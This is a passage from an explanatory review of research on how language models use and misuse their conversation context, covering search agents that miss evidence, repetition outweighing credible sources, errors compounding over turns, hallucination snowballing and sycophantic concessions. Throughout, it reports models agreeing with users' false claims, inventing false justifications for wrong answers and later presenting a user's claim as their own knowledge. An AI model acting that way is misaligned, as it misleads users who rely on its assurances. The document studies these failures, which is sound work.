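The formula assumes that the model can't answer without the source, which is nearly true of hard questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six search agents on BrowseComp-Plus. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

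"Retrieved" can mean only that a page appeared in a list of results with its title and a short preview. It is therefore useful to add a step:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(read, given found) × P(used, given read)

Suppose an agent finds the right page for 80% of questions, opens it half the time, and uses it correctly 90% of the time. It will answer 36% of questions correctly. A perfect search engine would raise this to only 45%, while an agent that opened every right page it found would reach 72%.

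Pagadala and colleagues found that reading search results was a serious bottleneck. They had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search with a hedged wrong answer in the context. When they raised the number of results per search from five to 20, the share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. But the agents opened such documents no more often, and their accuracy barely changed (up 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6).

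In another set of runs, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first list of results. Even so, the two agents opened a source that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the context, the gains were much larger:

| Change in accuracy compared with unaided search | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right page listed first | +10.0 points | +22.0 points |
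| Decisive passage delivered | +26.0 points | +57.1 points |

These runs used only about 25 questions per model, and Nemotron's gain from having the page listed first could be chance. Nemotron gained 22.4 points and Qwen3.5 gained 51.0 from receiving the decisive passage rather than a neutral one, which confirms that the passage's content mattered.

In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing. When it couldn't search, it answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages. The user sees no answer instead of a repeated mistake, but the earlier mistake remains uncorrected.

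### How a wrong idea steers the search

An earlier claim can also affect which evidence a model finds. Xiao and Yu studied this with invented facts, so that models could not already know the answers. In one condition, a user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check. This lowered the accuracy of the two GPT-5.6 models by 42 to 44 points but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

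The models that did worse failed at different steps:

- GPT-5.6 Luna often failed to find the evidence. The share of runs in which its searches returned a document supporting the right answer fell from 76% to 20.5%. It put the user's wrong name into 79% of its queries, and the search tool matched keywords, so it mostly got back documents about the wrong person.
- Qwen3-Next often failed to read it. Such a document appeared in its results in 66% of runs, but it opened one in only 25.5%.
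- MiniMax M2.5 often failed to use it. In 45% of the runs in which it opened a document supporting the right answer, it still gave the wrong one.

An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5 points. MiniMax became less accurate even though it opened more of the right documents when given the instruction.

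When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and mostly undetectable. This is a weak test of self-generated claims, because a model has little basis for keeping a guess about people who are unfamiliar to it.

When models do have relevant knowledge, they use it to direct their searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query to its first appearance. For every model, that information came from the model's own reasoning rather than a search result in more than half of the queries. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

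The same study removed all documents that supported the correct answers and let six models search the rest. Without search, the models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the reduced collection, this fell to 6.2%. The models often failed to keep a correct answer when their search didn't support it, although finding no support in a collection that lacks the relevant documents is not evidence that an answer is wrong.

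### Credible sources and repeated claims

When two sources in the context disagree, a model has to decide which to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much a source's name changed the probability of choosing its version:

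SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government office and B from a social media user, SP is 20 points. Averaging over thousands of pairs puts government sources first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both institutional sources to both individual ones, and every model preferred a table with a named source to one without.

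Repetition overrode this ranking. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 points, even though the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers attributed a single copy of the table to two different social media users, which could be real corroboration, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to additional sources. Telling them to ignore repetition reduced the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

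In a long chat, the model may repeat the 60,000 cap in its first answer, a draft budget and an email to the partners, while the funder's page appears once. The results suggest that the three copies could outweigh the page, but Schuster and colleagues tested tables from outside sources, not a model's own turns. Their models also had to choose an answer without reasoning first. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), repetition had less influence when the context already contained documents on both sides. Models in that study were also less likely to change their answer when the document supporting it came first, and in a chat the earlier answer always comes before the source that contradicts it.

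### When the evidence prevails

The funder's page is most likely to correct the model's earlier figure of 60,000 when the context includes a sentence that states the cap outright. A link to the page in a list of results is much less likely to correct it, because the model may never open the page. A page that says only that the funder has "revised its limits" is also weak evidence, since it gives the model grounds to doubt its figure but no replacement. The best reply is then that the cap is uncertain, but an earlier confident answer makes some models less likely to say so.

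Reasoning before answering may make revision easier. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when they learn of an exception, such as a bird turning out to be a penguin. It found a bias towards the original conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task type. With extended thinking on, Qwen3-32B showed almost no such bias on one of the two task types.

A model may change its answer without evaluating the evidence. The small models in the *MemToC* test would probably have switched to 45,000 after reading the funder's page, but they would probably have done the same if the page had been for the wrong year. A fair test of correction therefore needs to include cases where the earlier answer is right and the source is wrong.

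## How errors in the history lead to more errors

If the model in the grant example never reads the funder's page, the wrong cap of 60,000 euros stays in the conversation, along with the shares of 20,000 euros that depend on it. A careful person who started from the same cap would make the same mistakes.

Errors in the history can also harm later replies in less obvious ways. Three effects are easy to confuse:

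- Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own past errors in the context. After several wrong sums in the budget, the model becomes more likely to get an unrelated sum wrong.
- Snowballing is the production of further false claims that support or build on an earlier one. The 20,000-euro share is a simple case. It would be worse if the user asked why the cap was so high and the model invented a rule change that had raised it.
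- A premature assumption is a guess about a detail that the user hasn't given yet, which the model fails to drop when the user supplies the real detail. The model divides the budget equally, learns that one partner will do most of the work, and still returns something close to equal shares.

Correcting the cap would make it possible to fix the shares, but it would not lower a raised error rate, which also affects sums unrelated to the cap. A premature assumption may not start as an error, since equal shares were a reasonable guess until the user explained who was doing the work.

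### How small error rates add up

Long tasks often go wrong even if past errors have no effect on later ones. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The chance that it completes t steps without an error is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a model's horizon H as the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Solving pᴴ = s gives:

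H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The improvement looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes, which is false if models self-condition. Over 100 turns, a constant error rate of 1% produces one error on average. If the rate jumps to 5% after the first error and stays there, the average is about 2.5:

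Σ [0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.05 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻¹)] ≈ 2.5, summed over t = 1 to 100

Here 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ is the chance that the model has made no error before turn t.

Self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the first error, so 37% of runs contain no errors with or without it. Runs with at least one error average 3.9 errors with self-conditioning, compared with 1.6 without it. If a model self-conditions, a user who finds one mistake has more reason to check the rest of its work.

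### A running sum

To test whether the error rate changes, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

The replies were scored on task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If the true total is 40 but the model has written 50, and the next number is −15, then 35 counts as a correct update. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

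The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% per step would fail equally often. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones also had all the information they needed.

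Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, but this doesn't establish that earlier errors caused the drop, because models also tend to do worse as their context grows, even if everything in it is correct.

### Separating errors from length

Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share of the totals would be wrong. If a model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 after a history without errors, the decline comes from the length of the context. Any further decline after an equally long history with errors comes from the errors.

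Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the researchers raised the share of errors.

Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

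The researchers attribute this to training, in which a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way. If a transcript shows an assistant that often gets sums wrong, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a model has to learn a task from worked examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at learning from examples, which may be why their size didn't prevent the problem here. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

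The evidence also applies more to bad histories than to ordinary ones, because some of the altered histories consisted entirely of wrong answers, which a competent model would rarely produce in a normal chat. In the calculation above, the jump from 1% to 5% after a single error is illustrative, not measured.

### What reasoning changes

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

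Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handled each turn more independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

Ignoring earlier answers is easier in this task than in most conversations. The user's messages still contain every word, so a model can work out the total again from the beginning. In the grant example, however, a model may be unable to reconstruct a figure if the software has cleared the tool result behind it. If removing old reasoning is what protected the Qwen3 models, recent Claude models may benefit less, because they keep old reasoning by default.

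Models without this special training still made more errors after a bad history, even when prompted to reason step by step. Instructions to check the previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks were so long that they filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with these instructions and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better.

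More realistic tasks provide weaker evidence. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistance), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks in text form). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

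These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent might repeat a bad search because it has no better idea. Xiao and Yu's comparison is better evidence that the history itself contributes, because models changed approach less often after fruitless searches than after neutral ones.

### Longer histories

A single wrong number can persist for a long time without raising the error rate. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step record-keeping task with its thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the sum. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the history.

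The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, at about step 100, Serval raised the count in one of the model's replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the altered number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, all these later counts would be correct, because the model added one each time. When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

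When Serval placed a block of unrelated text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The unrelated text caused the first error, and the model then carried it forward. Any effect on codes and sums was too small to detect.

The study found no clear evidence that a longer history alone made errors more frequent. Errors in the codes and sums were 1.3 times as common after step 200 as before it on one computer and 1.5 times as common on another, but the uncertainty is too large to tell a modest increase from none. Errors in spotting duplicates rose about ninefold on the first computer, but some of the late duplicates repeated codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which made them harder to spot. When the repeated code was only 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed no more duplicates after step 200 than before. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half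 of the runs, compared with once in the first half. Self-conditioning could explain this, or the model could have been confusing codes as their number grew.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared histories of different lengths more directly, although the histories contained verdicts rather than errors. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. They answered each question either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the chance of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and 50 earlier questions had about the same effect as five. The effect was more than twice as large on questions the model answered inconsistently in new conversations.

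Not every model levelled off so early. In a follow-up, Temkit read the probability of "Yes" directly from two small models. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability was similar after 5 and 50 turns. Llama 3.2 3B's rose 4 points more after 50 turns than after 5 when the history was mostly "no", and 13 points more when the history was mostly "yes".

The direction of the shift is also unclear. Temkit concludes that models follow the majority of their earlier verdicts, and that this effect is stronger for "no". But by the paper's formula, a history of mostly "no" answers made "no" less likely, and in the follow-up both kinds of history made "Yes" more likely. The results are better evidence that a history changes a model's verdicts than that the model imitates its earlier ones.

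### False claims that support earlier ones

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) popularized the word "snowball" in this field with *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, it explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

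ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before writing any reasoning. The questions were too hard to answer reliably in one step. ChatGPT answered only 39.9% correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. The models then had to justify each wrong answer with further false claims. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The checks included only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have produced high rejection rates.

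Asking the models to think step by step before answering prevented most of the wrong answers. It eliminated errors on the senator questions but left error rates of up to 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, it usually made claims that it rejected when asked about them separately.

All of this happened within single replies, but the same could happen across turns. If the user asks the model to explain the 60,000-euro cap, the model is in much the same position as GPT-4 after writing "No".

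A model that rejects its own justification knows enough to avoid it. In many conversations the model doesn't know the right answer, so the first error has a different cause. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions. In each, one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, substituted the correct one, and had the model write the rest again.

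When Sadi and colleagues replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the drop does not by itself confirm that the first error caused the others. Among the 97 answers where they could compare the two replacements, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be chance. When they asked the question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases.

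So on these questions, the models lacked the knowledge and kept inventing details whether the fact they were given was true or false. They were not defending an answer that they could otherwise have recognised as false. The fall in errors may also come partly from the choice of answers. The researchers kept only those in which the model had already built on its error, so almost any fresh attempt was likely to look better.

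### False references that return

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) studied how errors recur over several turns. They asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and had another model write two natural follow-up questions for each. In the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. The researchers then searched the web to check whether the sources existed and supported the claims.

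For the research questions, they counted how many incorrect references from the first reply appeared again later:

| Model | Incorrect references in the first reply | Share that appeared again |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 12.5% |
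| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |

The models did not repeat most of their incorrect references. GPT-5.2 made far fewer of these errors than DeepSeek-Reasoner but repeated a much larger share of them. Thinking had no consistent effect on repetition, as it was associated with less in GPT-5.2 and more in GPT-5. The stability of the Qwen3 models in the running-sum task may therefore not extend to references.

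Repeating a false reference is also weak evidence that the earlier reply caused the later error. A model may repeat the reference because both replies draw on the same faulty memory, or because the follow-up question asks about it. To find out whether the earlier reply mattered, the researchers would have had to ask the same follow-up with the false reference removed from the history.

The rate of unsupported claims rose from turn to turn in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own mistakes. In programming, however, the rate of replies with invented software features fell. The researchers attribute the fall to conversations that began with broad requests and narrowed to small fixes, which left less room for invention. Part of the rise in the other subjects may likewise come from follow-up questions getting harder, rather than from earlier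 mistakes.

### Answers given too early

Some of the largest drops in performance in long conversations occur when the user reveals a task bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one example, the model must work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one detail in each later message.

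A model that answers before it is given the detail about melting will answer three hours. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour instead of 20, and the right answer is five hours. To reach it, the model has to discard its earlier calculation.

The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. Splitting the instructions lowered the average score by 39% compared with giving them all at once. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their scores fell by 36% and 39%.

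Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the best and worst results. A model's score near the top of its range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Removing the randomness from word choice helped little. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

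Laban and colleagues conclude that the models proposed full solutions too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those solutions. They also found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than those of the other models, which may explain why reasoning didn't help.

### Whether the model misreads the user

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They argue that an early, provisional answer is reasonable, because users want help and dislike endless questions. In their account, errors arise when the user adds a detail without objecting to the answer, because the model may take this as approval of its assumptions when the user meant it as a correction.

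They express this by splitting the model's performance into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible intent I

R is the reply, C is the conversation and I is what the user wants. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request it has understood, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second. They think larger models won't solve it, because greater size only makes a model better at guessing what an average user would want. They point out that models of very different sizes keep about 60% of their score in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

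To test the idea, they added a mediator, a model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request for the main model to answer. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Complete instructions | Split instructions | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

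The paper gives GPT-5.2's first average as 92.7, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. GPT-5.2 is from December 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, its score fell at least as much as the older GPT-4o-mini's, so a year and a half of progress had not removed the problem.

The improvement with the mediator could come from a clearer request, from the absence of the main model's earlier answers, or from both. The main model received the rewritten request in place of the conversation, so it no longer saw those answers. The mediator also followed a rule to ignore the assistant's replies when collecting the details.

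A comparison by Laban and colleagues helps separate the effect of an incomplete request from the effect of the model's earlier answers. At the end of some split conversations, they added a message that repeated all the details, so the request was complete and clear but the earlier answers were still in the context. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same details as a list in a new conversation.

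The first gain supports Liu and colleagues, since restating the request helped a great deal. Unclear intent doesn't easily explain the remaining 14-point gap. That gap could come from the model's earlier answers or from the longer context, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, with scores of 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

In the grant example, the user can reduce the first problem by saying explicitly that the equal shares no longer apply. But the old budget stays in the context, and the model may still copy from it.

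### Whether the damage keeps growing

A snowball grows as long as it rolls, but an error rate can rise and then level off. Suppose a model makes errors at a basic rate a, plus some fraction c of the share of its past replies that were wrong. The rate stops rising when it equals the share of errors already in the history:

r = a + c × r, so r = a / (1 − c)

With a basic rate of 1%, the error rate settles at 2% if c = 0.5 and at 10% if c = 0.9. It keeps rising only if c is 1 or more. Errors still accumulate when the rate is steady. At 10%, a conversation of 1,000 replies contains about 100 wrong ones.

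Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, found a similar levelling off, although they measured drift rather than errors. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and the user's original goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

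The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user pressed it over eight turns to be more conversational and add anecdotes. In another, it played a customer of an online shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, without rising steadily. Reminding the model of its goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

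To estimate the level, Dongre and colleagues checked whether the divergence tended to fall after it had been high. It did, and they interpret this as a force pulling the model back. But random ups and downs can produce the same pattern in such short conversations. Factual errors can also increase while the distance from GPT-4.1 stays stable. If a model repeats the wrong cap in every reply, and GPT-4.1 would do the same after reading the same history, the divergence stays low while the mistake spreads through the application.

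Models can regain some of the lost accuracy while the errors are still in the context. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. In the third turn, the user introduces something false, such as calling a cheetah a leopard, and the next questions build on it. The models' accuracy fell sharply in turns three to five, then recovered considerably in turn six, when the user asked them to look closely at the image again. The models had access to the photograph throughout but had stopped giving it enough weight. Since the false statement came from the user, part of the drop may be deference to the user rather than an effect of the models' own errors.

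## How agreement with a user becomes the model's own position

A false claim in the history can also start with the user. Suppose the model in the grant example says from memory that the funder does not pay for equipment. The user replies, "I'm fairly sure it does," without giving a reason, and the model answers, "You're right, equipment is an eligible cost." Twenty messages later, the user asks for a revised budget, and the model includes 9,000 euros for laptops. When the user asks whether that is safe, the model assures them that the funder covers equipment.

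This is sycophantic consistency, which happens in two steps. The model first accepts a user's claim without evidence, in order to agree. In later turns, when the history already contains the claim in the model's own words, the model defends it or builds on it. The user may take the model's assurance about the laptops as confirmation, although it was based only on what the user had said.

### Agreement, updating and stubbornness

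In plain sycophancy, the model only agrees with the user. A user asks, "Does the funder pay for equipment? I think it does," and the model answers yes, but it answers no in a new conversation where the user gives no opinion. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by adding a wrong belief to a question, such as that the capital of France is London. The wrong beliefs raised models' error rates. Models trained to be warmer had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when the user stated a wrong belief, and 6.8 points higher when the user didn't. This kind of test ends with the answer, so it can't show what happens to the claim later.

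If the user pastes a sentence from the funder's rules that lists equipment as eligible, and the model says, "That settles it, I was wrong," the model has updated honestly and should keep the new answer for the rest of the conversation. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) similarly distinguishes between users revising their opinions in response to evidence and drift caused by a model's nudging.

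A stubborn model reads the same pasted sentence and replies, "As I said earlier, equipment is not eligible." In a later turn, stubbornness and sycophantic consistency can look identical, because in both cases the model defends something it said before. To tell them apart, a reader has to check where the statement came from.

A user's claim can also be evidence. Someone who has managed three grants from this funder probably knows what it pays for, so the model should become more confident that equipment is eligible. The model goes wrong when it treats the matter as settled and later presents the claim as its own knowledge.

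### The first push

Early work on whether models give in to false claims mostly looked at single exchanges. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues instead tested whether persuasion over several turns could change a model's correct answers to factual questions. The most detailed recent study, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 200 questions with reasoning turned off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. On questions with a known answer, the user was always wrong.

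The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer. It excludes conversations in which the model had endorsed that answer before the user applied any pressure.

| Type of question | Ended with the user's answer |
|---|---|
| General and clinical facts, such as the boiling point of water | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
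| Logic puzzles where it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody knows, such as the exact number of stars in a small galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policies, such as gun control | 13.1% |
| Personal choices, such as a warm bath or a slow walk | 77.0% |

In total, 2,453 conversations ended this way. The model first endorsed the user's answer right after the first push in 84.0% of them, after the second in 9.3%, and after the third in 6.6%.

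More than half of the 2,453 conversations were about personal choices. If the user would rather have a bath, that is a good reason to recommend one, and nearly all of these endorsements began at the first push. In the remaining conversations, roughly two-thirds did, so the headline figure overstates how quickly factual concessions come.

How the user pushed made little difference. The model agreed in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated themselves, 12.9% when they added a fallacious argument, and 13.2% when they added emotion. The most effective addition, a claim that everyone else agreed, raised the rate to only 17.4%. Insisting that the model had "already agreed" earlier in the conversation, which was untrue when the user first said it, did not help either, with agreement in 13.1% of conversations.

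Whether models gave in depended on whether they could check the user's claim. On the harder puzzles, they gave in during 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, neither model adopted the user's answer to any puzzle or set of equations.

In many of these concessions, therefore, the model had no answer of its own and followed the user, who seemed to have one. This may be more excusable than flattery, but both add an unchecked claim to the conversation history. Models can also give a challenge too much weight for other reasons, as Gemma did when an adviser disagreed with it.

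### Whether concessions last

If agreement turned into a firm position, a model would rarely take it back. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model that had endorsed the user's answer after the first or second push dropped it after the third. They reported separately on conversations where the user's mood changed, such as from joyful to worried to hopeless.

| Model | Withdrawn when the user's mood changed | Withdrawn in other conversations |
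|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Across all the conversations, the models withdrew 573 of 2,785 concessions, or 21%. The other 79% are ambiguous evidence for the second step. The user was still pushing the same answer in every turn, so a model might have repeated its concession because of its own earlier words or because the user had just asked for it again. The withdrawals are more informative, since they happened despite that pressure.

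On questions with a known answer, the model returned to the right answer in only 23% of the cases where it withdrew a concession. In the rest, it gave a different answer or none.

The models also took back their agreement for reasons that had little to do with evidence. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preference 85% of the time when the user was joyful, and 30% one turn later, when the user was worried. A worried user may need different advice about a difficult friend, but the model was still responding to the user rather than holding a position.

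Measuring only at the end of a conversation can miss a concession that the model later withdrew. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the wrong answer to a hard puzzle at some point in 59.8% of conversations, but endorsed it at the end in only 12.5%. A user who copied the wrong answer into a document after the second turn would not have benefited from the later change.

Older models did not always hold on to what they had conceded. Kelley's University of Arizona news release, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in conversations with repeated false statements. Some models alternately accepted and rejected the same statement, which the researchers named "reverberation". Four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

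### Repeated doubt as a chain

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the user expresses doubt but never suggests an answer. They asked multiple-choice questions and then sent the same follow-up nine times, either "Think again," "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong." On mathematics problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. Repeating the question instead changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

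They described the changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here there are two states, right and wrong. Let *d* be the chance that the model drops a right answer in the next turn, and *r* the chance that it recovers from a wrong one. If *a* is the accuracy now, then:

next accuracy = (1 − d) × a + r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model starts at 80%, drops 10% of its right answers each turn and recovers from 5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy goes to 73%, then 67%, and keeps falling until it loses as many right answers as it gains. That happens at:

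long-run accuracy = r / (d + r) = 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 33%

The formula does not include the starting accuracy, so if the doubting goes on long enough, it makes no difference how good the first answer was.

He and colleagues estimated that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" would eventually lower Gemini's accuracy from 41.4% to 25.8%, and that repeating "You are wrong" would lower GPT-4.1 nano's from 31.5% to 21.8%. The chain's predictions were close to the measured accuracy. With "Think again", its prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8 for Gemini. On the very hard questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose by about two points from around 10%. The researchers think this may be because the model randomly switched away from wrong guesses.

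This kind of chain does not account for how long the model has held an answer. If positions hardened with time, an answer held for five turns would be less likely to change than one held for a single turn, and the chain would predict too much change late in the conversation. The good fit only weakly suggests that positions did not harden, because average accuracy over thousands of questions can follow the formula even if the model rarely changes its answer on some questions and often does on others. The chain also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as no change.

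### Stated views and actions

A model's stated views can differ from the views its actions imply. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its view, had it do something that added text to its context, and asked again. To measure action, they gave the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant might.

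In the persuasion condition, another model spent ten rounds arguing against the model's views on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. In the reading condition, the model read long political texts and then answered questions on issues such as gun control, without anyone trying to persuade it. The table shows the share of views and actions that changed.

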